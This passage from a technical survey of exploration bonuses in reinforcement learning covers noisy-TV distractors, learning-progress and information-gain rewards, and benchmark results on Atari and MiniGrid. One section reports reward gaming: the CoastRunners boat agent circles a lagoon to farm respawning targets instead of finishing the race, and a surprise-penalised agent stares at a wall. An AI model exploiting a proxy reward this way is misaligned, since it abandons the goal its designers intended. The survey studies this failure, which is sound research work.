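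The next experiments used grid worlds with four and six rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. When this action was available, an agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus visited far fewer places, while the agent with the corrected bonus was almost unaffected.

In tests on *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an added action replaced the next frame with photographs. The photographs distracted agents that used random network distillation or inverse-model features, and a curiosity bonus corrected by subtracting the noise did better than both methods. Without the photographs, both did better than the corrected bonus, which predicted raw pixels. In *Bank Heist*, the correction kept the agent from getting stuck in a loop. The agent explored more of the maze but scored fewer points, because the loop had been a good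 way to score.

This method's weakness is that it estimates noise from the network's own errors, which also reflect what the network hasn't learned yet. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the method will separate the two cleanly. The estimates may also become less reliable in less familiar territory, where a curiosity bonus matters most. An estimate that is too high there removes the reward for a real discovery, while one that is too low rewards the agent for noise again.

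Hou and colleagues found that the separation also takes time. When they repeated the test with digits, the corrected bonus took about 400 training steps to fall to zero for both kinds of pair. Until then, it differed between the two kinds, so an agent could still prefer the random ones.

### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Hou and colleagues return to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding progress. Their method, *learning progress monitoring*, updates the forward model at regular intervals and compares its error with that of the previous version. A second network, g, learns to predict how large the previous version's error would be for a given observation o and action a. The bonus is

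g(o, a) − log(error)

Here, the error is the current model's mean squared error, and g predicts the logarithm of the previous model's error. Suppose an update reduces the error for opening a door from 0.4 to 0.1. The agent earns log 0.4 − log 0.1, or about 1.39, for opening the door. For the television, the expected error is the same before and after the update, so the bonus averages zero and the agent gains nothing by continuing to watch, although individual pictures may earn a little more or less.

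A simpler design would keep the old forward model and compare its error with the updated model's error on the same observation. Hou and colleagues prove that this comparison can give a negative bonus even when the model has learned something. Using the expected error avoids this problem and ties the bonus to information gain. The proof assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution with the same variance everywhere. A maze with one television doesn't meet this condition because its noise is concentrated in one place. The support for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments.

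In the test with digits, the bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 steps. Hou and colleagues then measured exploration in a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable positions and no extrinsic reward. In one version, a wall of the middle room displayed random pixels. In another, the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Their agent visited 1,434 positions on average with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any rival in either case. Without noise, it was slightly behind the best rival, which visited 1,276.

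They also compared the methods on a version of *Mountain Car* with an extra control. Whenever the agent set this control above zero, the car stayed where it was and the agent received a random observation. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and recorded the average number the agent reached over five runs. One of the competing methods, an *ensemble*, trains several forward models and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree.

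| Bonus | Regions reached without noise | Regions reached with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

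Inverse-model features went from one of the best choices to the worst once the agent could trigger the noise. Subtracting the noise did little better, although that method was designed for this situation. The method had also explored little without noise, so it may be poorly suited to this task.

The relative drop makes learning progress monitoring look somewhat better than it was, because without noise it explored less than the ensemble or the inverse-model features. With noise, it reached 67.0% of the regions and the ensemble reached 61.0%, but the result for learning progress monitoring varied by about 15 points between runs, so five runs don't establish a clear lead. Part of every drop may also be unrelated to curiosity, because an agent that used the extra control at random would spend many of its steps standing still.

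The results in Atari games support the same conclusion. When idle actions produced random photographs, the score with learning progress monitoring fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. With another recent method, which rewards differences between states, the score in *Space Invaders* fell to zero. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, without added noise, learning progress monitoring began to score meaningfully within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

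Rewarding progress can also mislead an agent. Because the bonus uses logarithms, reducing an error from 0.004 to 0.001 earns as much as reducing it from 0.4 to 0.1, so an agent may keep refining predictions that are already good enough. The bonus also depends only on whether the model is improving, so an agent watching a television that repeated a long, fixed programme would earn a bonus until its model had learned the whole programme, even if nothing in it helped the agent find the exit.

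## Does paying for information instead of surprise avoid the trap?

An information gain bonus rewards observations that change the agent's beliefs about its environment, so a noisy television should not trap the agent. Once the agent knows the pictures are random, seeing another one does not change its beliefs and earns no bonus.

If the agent still has something to learn from a noisy source, an information bonus fades quickly. Suppose the robot's initial uncertainty about the fixed number measured by the noisy gauge on the maze wall has a variance of 1, like the noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The first reading then provides 0.5 bits of information on average, the tenth 0.07 and the hundredth 0.007. A bonus equal to the squared prediction error would still average about 1 for the hundredth reading.

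Rewarding information instead of surprise may not be enough, for two reasons. First, the information may be useless for the task. Lidayan and colleagues warn that information gain could distract an agent in an environment with many irrelevant things to learn. Second, rewarding changes in belief may favour a way of learning that teaches the agent less.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) examine the second problem. They work out which policies earn the most under each bonus, without training agents, then ask how much an agent following those policies would find out.

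### An alarm and a lively display

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it chooses one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes blank. In play mode, the agent gets no report, but the display stays active and shows a coloured digit. The agent chooses the digit by pressing buttons, and a fair coin determines the colour. The agent knows these rules from the start, so it learns nothing from the display. In both modes, display steps alternate with alarm steps, when the agent observes whether the alarm rings.

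The possible worlds differ only in whether and when the alarm rings. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first alarm step, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

To compare two policies, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the history collected by one could stand in for what the other would have seen. A *decoder* is a rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns one policy's history into an imitation of the other's. It must work without knowing which world the agent is in. If E is the history that the agent collects and T is the history to imitate, the error is

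δ(E, T) = smallest over decoders G of [ largest over worlds Q of d(G(E), T) ]

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the imitation is perfect and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. A policy explores at least as well as another if it can reproduce any finite part of the other's history as accurately as required, given enough time to collect evidence. It explores strictly better if the other policy cannot do the same for it.

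An agent that inspects can reproduce everything, because its history contains the answer and all the alarm observations, and the decoder can toss its own coins to imitate the display. An agent that plays can't reproduce the answer. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or never ring, and the agent's history is the same in both cases. The decoder therefore has to give the same answer in both, so it can do no better than guess, with an error of 1/2. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2, and waiting longer does not reduce it.

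### Bonuses that skip the inspection

The count bonus favours play because an active display produces more varied observations. Viteri and colleagues use a version that gives 1/√(N + 1) for an observation already made N times. After inspection, nearly every observation is a zero. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that inspects gets a total bonus of at most about 65, while one that plays can get at least 85. They prove that every optimal policy skips inspection if the total covers 64 steps or more. With no time limit and no discounting, every policy's total is infinite, so the bonus no longer distinguishes between policies.

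A surprise reward gives the agent −log₂ q for an observation it expected with probability q. At the start, the observation has four equally likely values in either mode, so the reward is two bits whether the observation contains the answer or a random digit. After that, each display step gives one bit in play mode, for the colour, and nothing in inspection mode. The alarm steps give at least as much reward on average in play mode as in inspection mode, because in play mode the agent knows less about when the alarm will ring. Every optimal policy therefore skips inspection, whatever the discount factor. A related reward, −q, leads to the same result.

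When the reward is empowerment, the agent keeps the display active because it can choose the digit. In Viteri and colleagues' version, the agent receives one bit of reward for this influence at every active display step and none at other steps. The optimal policies again never inspect, whether the reward is discounted or averaged over time.

They also construct small environments in which other popular bonuses fail. One such bonus rewards an agent for spreading its time evenly over the states. In an environment with three states, a test always leads to the state that reveals the unknown fact, while a random move leads to either of two states with equal probability. The random move spreads visits more evenly, so an agent that maximizes this bonus never takes the test. Another bonus requires an agent's skills to lead to different states. In a second environment, agents with an optimal set of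 two skills therefore read the unknown fact at most half the time.

These results concern optimal policies in environments designed to expose a weakness. They don't show how often the same problem occurs in ordinary tasks, or whether a learning algorithm would find these policies.

### Why the discount matters for information gain

An agent that maximises discounted information gain does inspect. The answer gives it one bit immediately. By the end of the first alarm step, the agent that inspected has learned 1.5 bits on average, compared with 0.81 for the agent that plays. The inspecting agent stays ahead at every later step, so its discounted total is higher for any discount factor below 1.

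Without discounting, this advantage disappears. Lidayan and colleagues note that information gain is a reduction in entropy, so it adds up like potential-based shaping without a discount. The intermediate values cancel, and the average total is the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. The agent starts with two bits of uncertainty about the alarm. If it plays, it will eventually hear any alarm that rings. If it hears nothing for ten alarm steps, the probability that the alarm will still ring is 1 in 1,025. Its average uncertainty approaches zero, so every policy earns two bits in total.

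Whether this tie is a real failure depends on how we judge a policy. An agent that is almost certain the alarm will never ring has lost very little if its prior is right. The error of 1/2 remains because Viteri and colleagues judge each policy in the worst possible world, and there is always a world in which the alarm rings just after the agent stops listening. Averaging the error over the prior instead would shrink it to zero.

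### Three bits in stages or four at once

Their other main example does not depend on rare worlds. Four fair coins have landed out of sight, so there are sixteen equally likely worlds. The agent can choose to see all four coins at once, or to see only three, one at a time. Seeing all four is clearly better for exploration.

Viteri and colleagues compare four rewards for a change in belief. Let q be the agent's old probability for a world and p the new one, and add up over all the worlds:

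- Information gain: Σ p · log₂(p/q)
- Brier reward: Σ (p − q)²
- Hellinger reward: Σ (√p − √q)²
- Absolute reward: Σ |p − q|

The table shows the total rewards without discounting.

| Reward | Four coins at once | Three coins in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

Under the Hellinger and absolute rewards, the agent earns more for seeing three coins one at a time than for seeing all four at once, even though it learns less. The absolute reward adds up how much each world's probability changes. When the agent sees one coin, half of the remaining worlds double in probability and the other half drop to zero. These changes always add up to 1, so three coins seen one at a time earn 3. When the agent sees all four at once, the true world rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen fall from 1/16 to 0,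 which earns 15/16 + 15/16, or about 1.88. No single change in belief can earn more than 2, however much the agent learns from it.

The absolute reward thus works like an odometer, measuring the length of the route. The average totals of information gain and the Brier reward depend only on the agent's starting and final beliefs, so splitting the same lesson into stages does not increase them. The agent still prefers three coins under the Hellinger and absolute rewards at any discount factor of 0.9 or higher.

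In the alarm example, however, both of these rewards lead the agent to inspect. They do so even without discounting, when information gain and the Brier reward produce a tie. A designer who tested the four rewards on only one of the examples could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### A guarantee for finitely many worlds

Viteri and colleagues prove a positive result for finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, with a prior that gives every world nonzero probability. If one policy explores strictly better than another, it has a higher undiscounted total of information gain, and the same is true of the Brier reward. If some policy can reproduce what every other policy would have seen, only policies with this property maximise the total. The theorem holds even if the agent cannot identify its world with certainty.

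The proof relies on a small average error ruling out a large error in any one world. With sixteen equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in each. But in the alarm example, later alarms are less and less likely, so an agent can be completely wrong about a late one while barely changing the average.

The guarantee does not extend to discounted rewards, which most agents maximise. Suppose an agent can press only one of two switches. The red switch reveals one bit of information immediately. The green switch reveals the same bit and another one, but 20 steps later. The green switch is better for exploration, but with a discount factor of 0.95 its two bits are worth only 2 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.72, so the agent will press the red switch. With a discount factor of 0.99 it would press the green switch, unless the delay were much longer.

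### A score without these failures, and its cost

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that increases with every strict improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many worlds. They make a list of experiments that can detect any such improvement, and calculate

score = 1 − Σ wⱼ · ℓⱼ

Here ℓⱼ is the error that remains in reproducing experiment j after unlimited time, and the positive weights wⱼ add up to 1.

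The designer has to choose the weights, which can affect what the agent learns. Suppose the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits and makes the other inaccessible. If it reads the first bit with probability s, the errors for the two bits are (1 − s)/2 and s/2. No policy can make both errors zero, so which bit the agent reads depends on the weights.

A more serious limitation is that no algorithm can calculate the score for every policy. To prove this, Viteri and colleagues consider an agent that can reveal a hidden bit at any step. Its policy simulates a computer program, a little further at each step, and reveals the bit only if the program stops. If the program eventually stops, the policy explores as well as one that reveals the bit immediately, but if it runs for ever, the agent learns nothing. An algorithm that could calculate the score for every policy could therefore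 determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. The same argument applies to undiscounted information gain, which would be one bit if the program stops and zero if it doesn't.

For very short interactions, Viteri and colleagues could calculate reproduction errors directly. In 22 sets of four or eight worlds, they let each agent make three observations, then measured how well it could reproduce the hardest of 32,768 four-step experiments. In 18 sets, policies that minimised the average error over three-step experiments did better than policies that maximised the Brier reward. The error-minimising policies tied in two sets and did worse in two.

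In an earlier test on ten sets of worlds, however, with a different measure of success, a similar score never beat the Brier reward and lost to it five times. The researchers also designed the later analysis after looking at the cases, and they do not claim that their score is better in general.

### A practical approximation

Agents that learn from images can't keep exact beliefs over possible worlds. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) approximate these beliefs with an ensemble of five forward models. Where the models have had enough data, their predictions should agree, even on the average result of a random event. Disagreement between the predictions therefore indicates that the agent still has something to learn.

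An existing method, *Plan2Explore*, pays for this disagreement at each step separately. But the agent plans by imagining 15 steps ahead, and several of those steps may reveal the same fact. Plan2Explore pays in full for each of them. *Conditional information gain* subtracts what the earlier steps of the plan would already have taught the agent:

rₜ = log(Dₜ + n − Rₜ)

Dₜ is the disagreement at step t, n is an estimate of the noise, and Rₜ is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps account for. Suppose D is 4 at two successive steps and n is 1. If the steps concern unrelated facts, R is 0 and each step earns log 5, or about 1.61. If the models disagree in exactly the same way at both steps, R at the second step is 4²/(4 + 1) = 3.2, and that step earns only log 1.8, or about 0.59.

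Joseph and colleagues compared this bonus with six others on twelve tasks, with five runs of each. The agents received no extrinsic reward. The researchers measured either how often the agents happened to solve the task or how much of the environment they covered. Five of the tasks contained a distractor that the agent could trigger. In three grid worlds, for example, an otherwise useless "drop" action randomly changed the colours of the floor or of an added orb.

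In these three grid worlds, only conditional information gain and Plan2Explore still solved the task a meaningful number of times, and conditional information gain solved it more often in each. It also kept nearly all of its coverage when a simulated four-legged robot could change the colours of its maze's walls. In the fifth distractor task, a puzzle with nine buttons, a bonus that multiplied Plan2Explore's reward by a reward for novelty within the episode did better. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

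Without distractors, conditional information gain solved a task with seven rooms about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. In a maze with locked and blocked doors, however, a bonus for visiting many different states led to about twice as many successes as conditional information gain. Joseph and colleagues scaled the scores on each task so that the best was 1, and conditional information gain had the highest mean and median scaled scores over all twelve tasks.

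Both ensemble methods can be distracted for some time, because models trained on a limited number of random pictures can disagree about them. Joseph and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the methods as immune to the distractors by construction. Plan2Explore lost coverage in the maze with changing walls, and the ensemble that Hou and colleagues tested lost coverage on the noisy *Mountain Car*.

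### All evidence or only useful evidence

These tests used random distractors, so they don't show what happens when the agent can learn something real but useless. The reproduction standard doesn't address this either. Viteri and colleagues count all evidence about the agent's world, while the value of information (VOI) counts only what can raise the return. If the task gives no reward for knowing about the alarm, an agent that skips the inspection loses no VOI.

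Suppose the maze robot knows that the exit is ten moves to the east. A gallery ten moves to the west has eight pictures, each equally likely to be a portrait or a landscape. The pictures have nothing to do with the exit. The discount factor is 0.9, and leaving the maze earns a reward of 1.

| | Straight to the exit | Gallery first, then the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained | 0 bits | 8 bits |
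| VOI of what the robot learned | 0 | 0 |
| Extrinsic return | 0.39 | 0.05 |

The robot that visits the gallery explores strictly better by the reproduction standard. A decoder can easily imitate the direct walk to the exit, but if it hasn't seen the pictures, it has only a 1 in 256 chance of guessing all eight correctly. The detour is a waste of time for the task, yet an information gain bonus of more than about 0.11 per bit is enough to send the robot to the gallery first.

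The appropriate standard depends on whether the designer has chosen a task. The broader standard suits training before that choice, because an agent that can reproduce every experiment has the evidence it needs for any later decision about its world. Once the task is fixed, gathering evidence that can't affect the return is wasted effort.

This distraction is temporary. After one visit, the robot knows the pictures and no longer earns a bonus for them, so in the next episode it walks straight to the exit. A prediction-error bonus for random pictures would keep attracting it. But if the gallery had thousands of rooms, each with new pictures to learn, the robot could spend its whole training there, earning an information gain bonus for real learning at every step.

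## What other harm from added rewards has been measured?

Pseudo-rewards that signal the value of opportunity (VOO) can also mislead an agent. The two best-known cases are the agent that stares at a wall and the racing boat that collected points instead of finishing the race. Designers can't tell from these cases how often bonuses do harm, so researchers have trained agents with and without bonuses on the same sets of tasks.

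### A blank wall in a safe world

Berseth and colleagues' surprise penalty worked in *Tetris* because unpredictable positions in that game are usually bad, and because the agent has to act to keep the board orderly.

In a safe and quiet environment, neither condition holds. The agent can make its next observation perfectly predictable by standing in front of a blank wall, and it never finds what is elsewhere. Lidayan and colleagues take this case from Nicholas Rhinehart and colleagues (2021).

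Even a small penalty for surprise can make the robot stay still. Suppose the maze robot faces a wall ten moves from the exit and loses β for every bit of surprise. It loses nothing by looking at the wall, which never surprises it. On the way to the exit, it predicts each new view with probability 1/4, so each step brings two bits of surprise and a penalty of 2β. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ten penalties total about 13β at the start, and the exit reward is worth 0.39. If β is above about 0.03, the robot does best by staying where it is. That penalty would be appropriate if each unfamiliar step carried a risk of damage worth 0.06 on average.

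### A boat that scored points and never finished

In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they score points by hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe including the game in an internal benchmark and training an agent on its score, assuming that a high score would mean a well-driven race.

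The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way. On average it scored 20% higher than human players, and its score was higher than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

The score is a good guide to progress when the boat passes each target once. Here the targets came back, so the boat could raise its score without making progress. Similarly, the bicycle that rode in circles could earn the same reward again on every lap.

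A blog post by DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. This is fair if finishing the race is the extrinsic reward, but the agent received nothing for finishing, so the points were its entire reward. Rewriting them as differences in potential would have removed the advantage of circling, but it would not have given the agent a reason to finish, because every policy would have earned the same return.

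### Four bonuses on sixty Atari games

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) ran the largest controlled comparison of bonuses in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, which extends their 2019 workshop paper, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They tested Curiosity, random network distillation and two versions of pseudo-counts that differ in the model used to assign probabilities to images.

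Every agent used the same learning algorithm, *Rainbow*, which combines several improvements to the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning. Each agent trained for 200 million frames. At every step, the game repeated the agent's previous action with probability 1/4, which made the games less predictable. The researchers tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was usual in the field, and used the same settings for all the other games.

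The baseline for the bonuses was *ε-greedy* exploration, which takes occasional random actions. The agents with bonuses also took these random actions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the bonus. Another method, *Noisy Networks*, explores without a bonus by adding noise to the network's weights, and learns how much noise to add.

The table gives scores after 200 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues had classed the first seven games as hard to explore, with rare rewards. The last four are easy to explore. The pseudo-counts are from the older version.

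| Game | ε-greedy only | Random network distillation | Pseudo-counts | Curiosity | Noisy Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| *Private Eye* | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| *Solaris* | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
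| *Freeway* | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| *Pitfall!* | −5.3 | −1.8 | −6.5 | −35.9 | −15.7 |
| *Asterix* | 17,337 | 18,773 | 14,856 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
| *Beam Rider* | 5,791 | 6,416 | 5,434 | 6,499 | 6,016 |
| *Seaquest* | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| *Space Invaders* | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

The bonuses made a large difference on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The workshop paper reported that they were on par with ε-greedy exploration on five of six hard games. In the fuller version, Taïga and colleagues found them comparable to ε-greedy on the hard games other than *Montezuma's Revenge*, except for *Gravitar*, where every bonus lowered the score by 28% to 38%.

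Scores described as "comparable" can differ widely. In *Private Eye*, the final scores differ by a factor of five. Between 100 and 200 million frames, however, the score for random network distillation rose from 3,372 to 19,422 while the score for pseudo-counts fell from 10,081 to 5,277, so a ranking based on this game would depend on when training stopped.

In the workshop paper, the researchers concluded that bonuses typically hurt performance on easier games. In the fuller study, the older pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy exploration on every easy game in the table except *Seaquest*, while Curiosity and random network distillation roughly matched ε-greedy. Over all 60 games, the researchers found that bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much.

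Their published scores allow a simple count. Random network distillation ended above ε-greedy exploration in 25 games and below it in 34. The older pseudo-counts ended above it in 18 and below it in 41. Noisy Networks, which leave the reward alone, ended above it in 44. Many of the differences are too small to mean much, but a few are not:

- In *Chopper Command*, random network distillation reduced the score from 12,578 to 2,675.
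- In *Elevator Action*, the agent with the older pseudo-counts scored zero at every stage of training, while the agent without a bonus reached 75,946.
- In *Enduro*, a racing game, the agent with Curiosity scored 1,683 after 50 million frames, 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million. The agent without a bonus stayed above 2,100 throughout this period.
- In *Tennis*, the agents with pseudo-counts scored about 23, while the one without a bonus ended at about zero.

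The *Enduro* agent's score collapsed after it had already learned to play, so the harm went beyond a slow start. A designer who stopped the comparison at 10 million frames, when Curiosity was slightly ahead, would have missed the collapse.

### Why *Montezuma's Revenge* gave a better impression

Researchers had measured much of the progress in exploration on this one game, and they had changed more than the bonus from one method to the next. Bellemare and colleagues trained their agent for 100 million frames, while the original agent with random network distillation trained for 1.97 billion. When Taïga and colleagues gave both bonuses the same learner and number of frames, random network distillation ended only 3% ahead.

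*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* tested only the bonus from random network distillation. It left out the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with the bonus, which were critical to the method's final performance. The result therefore does not rule out that the complete method was better than pseudo-counts.

The change of learner explains some of the progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but not most of it. An older agent with pseudo-counts reached 3,459 points after 100 million frames. Rainbow with the same kind of bonus reached 5,119 points in the same number of frames, about 50% more, but only 780 without a bonus. The two agents with pseudo-counts differed in other ways too, so this is a rough estimate, but the bonus clearly mattered more in this game than the change of learner.

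On the other hard games, the choice of learner explains much more of the scores. Researchers had classed these games as hard because a DQN with ε-greedy exploration could not reach high scores, but Rainbow often can. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide part of a bonus's benefit. It stores past transitions and replays those with large errors more often, so it can learn a lot from a rare event it has met only a few times. A simpler learner may need a bonus to make it repeat the event.

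Earlier results with the simpler learner are consistent with this. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) compared a DQN with a prediction-error bonus to a DQN with ε-greedy exploration on 14 Atari games, chosen because they were hard for earlier methods. The agents with the bonus learned significantly faster. In one game, the player had to resurface at the right time. The prediction model predicted resurfacing poorly, so the bonus for it was high, and the agent eventually learned to do it.

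The regret lemma would lead one to expect this, since a better learner leaves fewer bad choices for a bonus to correct.

Taïga and colleagues also checked whether tuning on *Montezuma's Revenge* had made the bonuses perform worse on other games. They retuned two of them on *Pong*, *Asterix*, *Seaquest*, *Q\*bert* and *Breakout*. For the older pseudo-counts, the best weight fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, and the advantage over ε-greedy exploration in *Seaquest* rose from 120% to 140%. Neither bonus improved on easy games outside these five. But for random network distillation, retuning gave the same weight as before, so it could hardly have changed that bonus's results.

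The researchers also extended training to a billion frames on the hard games and on the easy games in the table. Scores on the easy games kept rising, with and without bonuses. On most of the hard games, scores levelled off or fell, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* only the agent using random network distillation kept improving. The agents might have scored higher with settings tuned for a billion frames.

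### How bonuses change behaviour in small grid worlds

The boat race showed that an agent's score does not reveal how it behaves, so Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, recorded where agents went. They used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees a seven-by-seven square of cells. They included tasks that an agent can learn without a bonus, to have ordinary behaviour for comparison.

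In two of the five tasks, one on a small map and one on a large map, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. In the third, it crosses an empty room to a goal in the corner. In the fourth, it has to find a goal among four connected rooms, with the start and the goal in new places each time. In the fifth, it has to open a red door and then a blue one. The agent earns a reward only if it succeeds, and earns more if it is quick.

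All agents used PPO, with bonuses based on visit counts, policy entropy or Curiosity. The researchers chose the weight of each bonus separately for each task, from 1 down to one millionth, and trained ten agents for every combination. They report the training length inconsistently, as 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames. Their other settings imply about 2 million per agent, since 16 copies of the environment each ran for 128 frames per round over 1,000 rounds.

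Besides the return, they measured the share of cells that the agents visited, and drew maps of where the trained agents spent their time. They also calculated a *policy divergence*:

(1/N) · Σ |S(x, y) − S′(x, y)|

S(x, y) is the number of steps that an agent with a bonus spends in cell (x, y), S′(x, y) is the number for an agent without one, and N is the length of the test, 5,000 steps. The divergence is 0 if the two agents spend equal time in every cell, and 2 if they have no visited cells in common. Half the divergence is the share of its time that one agent would have to spend in different cells to match the other, so a divergence of 0.4 means 20%.

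**Where the bonuses helped.** On the large map with the key, agents with a count bonus learned the task in four of ten runs, while agents with the plain entropy bonus, the Curiosity bonus or no bonus never learned it. If the count bonus were no better than no bonus, all four successes would go to the count-bonus agents only about 4% of the time. On the small map, agents with any of the three bonuses reached the highest reward sooner than agents without one, and those with the count bonus reached it soonest. Agents without a bonus failed in two of their ten runs there, and agents with the entropy bonus also failed twice.

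In the four rooms, all three bonuses lowered the average reward, though the count bonus lowered it only slightly. The bonuses also did not make agents cover more of the map. Agents with the entropy bonus mostly stayed in their first room early in training, and those with Curiosity spent so long in the first rooms that they seldom reached the goal. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues think the bonus distracted them from the task.

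The bonuses had mixed results. In the empty room, which agents could easily solve without a bonus, the count and entropy bonuses sped up learning slightly, but Curiosity did not. One agent with the entropy bonus later forgot what it had learned. With the two coloured doors, agents without a bonus learned the task in eight of ten runs, while agents with the count bonus or Curiosity learned it in all ten. The entropy bonus was associated with a poor policy that ignored the blue door.

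The bonuses also changed how trained agents moved, sometimes for the better. Agents trained with a count-based bonus still took several routes to the key on the small map and visited its edges. In the task with the coloured doors, though, agents trained with Curiosity took a more direct path than agents without a bonus, which wandered between the doors. The researchers concluded that most bonuses brought behaviour closer to the ideal, at least within this short training period.

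The table gives the policy divergences for the four tasks that agents could learn without a bonus, with the weight of the bonus in brackets.

| Task | Counts | Entropy | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, small map | 0.40 (1) | 0.43 (0.001) | 0.31 (0.1) |
| Empty room | 0.42 (0.01) | 0.77 (0.00005) | 0.27 (0.01) |
| Four rooms | 0.62 (1) | 0.84 (0.00001) | 0.76 (0.05) |
| Red and blue doors | 0.50 (1) | 0.99 (0.000001) | 0.77 (0.000001) |

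The largest divergence, 0.99, was measured for a bonus with a weight of one millionth. With six actions, the entropy of a policy is at most 1.79, so at the discount factor of 0.99 an agent could collect at most about 0.0002 from this bonus, compared with a task reward close to 1. Such a small amount could hardly have made the agent spend half its time in different places, unless the software enlarged the bonus before adding it.

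A more likely cause is that PPO agents vary between runs. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues do not report how far two agents without a bonus diverge from each other, so it is unclear how much of each figure is due to chance. Chance may also explain the result with the coloured doors, where Curiosity appeared to raise successes from eight to ten in ten runs despite a weight of one millionth. If the bonus had no effect, two failures in twenty runs would both fall in the group without the bonus about 24% of the time. The result on the large map with the key is more convincing than any of the divergences.

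### What separates the tasks

Bonuses helped most where agents rarely reached a reward without them, as in *Montezuma's Revenge* and on the large map with the key. They were least useful, and sometimes harmful, where agents could find rewards without them. But bonuses did not always help when rewards were rare. In *Pitfall!*, no agent scored above zero, with or without a bonus.

The bonus also has to lead the agent towards the reward. On the map with the key, the agent has to go through a locked door into a room it has never seen to reach the goal, so a bonus for visiting new places leads it in the right direction. On the map with four rooms, the goal may be in any of them, and an agent that explores one room thoroughly takes longer to reach the others.

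The effect of a bonus also depends on whether the agent can recognise a familiar state. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared counts, Curiosity, entropy and skill discovery in MiniGrid. Counts gave the best exploration when the agent received a compact description of the nearby cells. When it received colour images instead, the count bonus had to count short codes computed from the images, and its performance dropped sharply. The entropy bonus, which does not require recognising states, suffered less. Skill discovery did not help agents explore.

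These comparisons depend on details that have little to do with the bonus. *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that differences between published bonuses may come from how researchers scaled them or from network design. In MiniGrid's four rooms, agents reached rewards of about 0.9 in Kayal and colleagues' experiments but only about 0.6 in those of Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, who suspect that the earlier agents trained on a single arrangement of the map.

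If the map changes between episodes, it also matters how long the agent remembers its visits. A *global* bonus counts visits over all of training, while an *episodic* one restarts the count in each episode. Kayal and colleagues cite one study in which episodic bonuses contributed more than global ones in MiniGrid, and another in which global bonuses worked well when episodes had much in common. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) found that agents learned the small map with the key in 17 of 20 runs with an episodic count bonus, compared with 11 of 20 without any bonus. But an episodic bonus does not fade during training, so if its weight is too high, an agent may keep wandering after it has learned where to go.

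## Which bonuses leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A designer can't easily predict from the results in Atari games and grid worlds whether a particular bonus will do harm. The designer can instead restrict the form of the bonus so that any behaviour that maximises the shaped return also maximises the extrinsic return. This property is called *optimality preservation*, and potential-based shaping has it when the potential depends only on the agent's position. Curiosity bonuses depend on the agent's experience, so Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on that experience too.

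### A potential for every history

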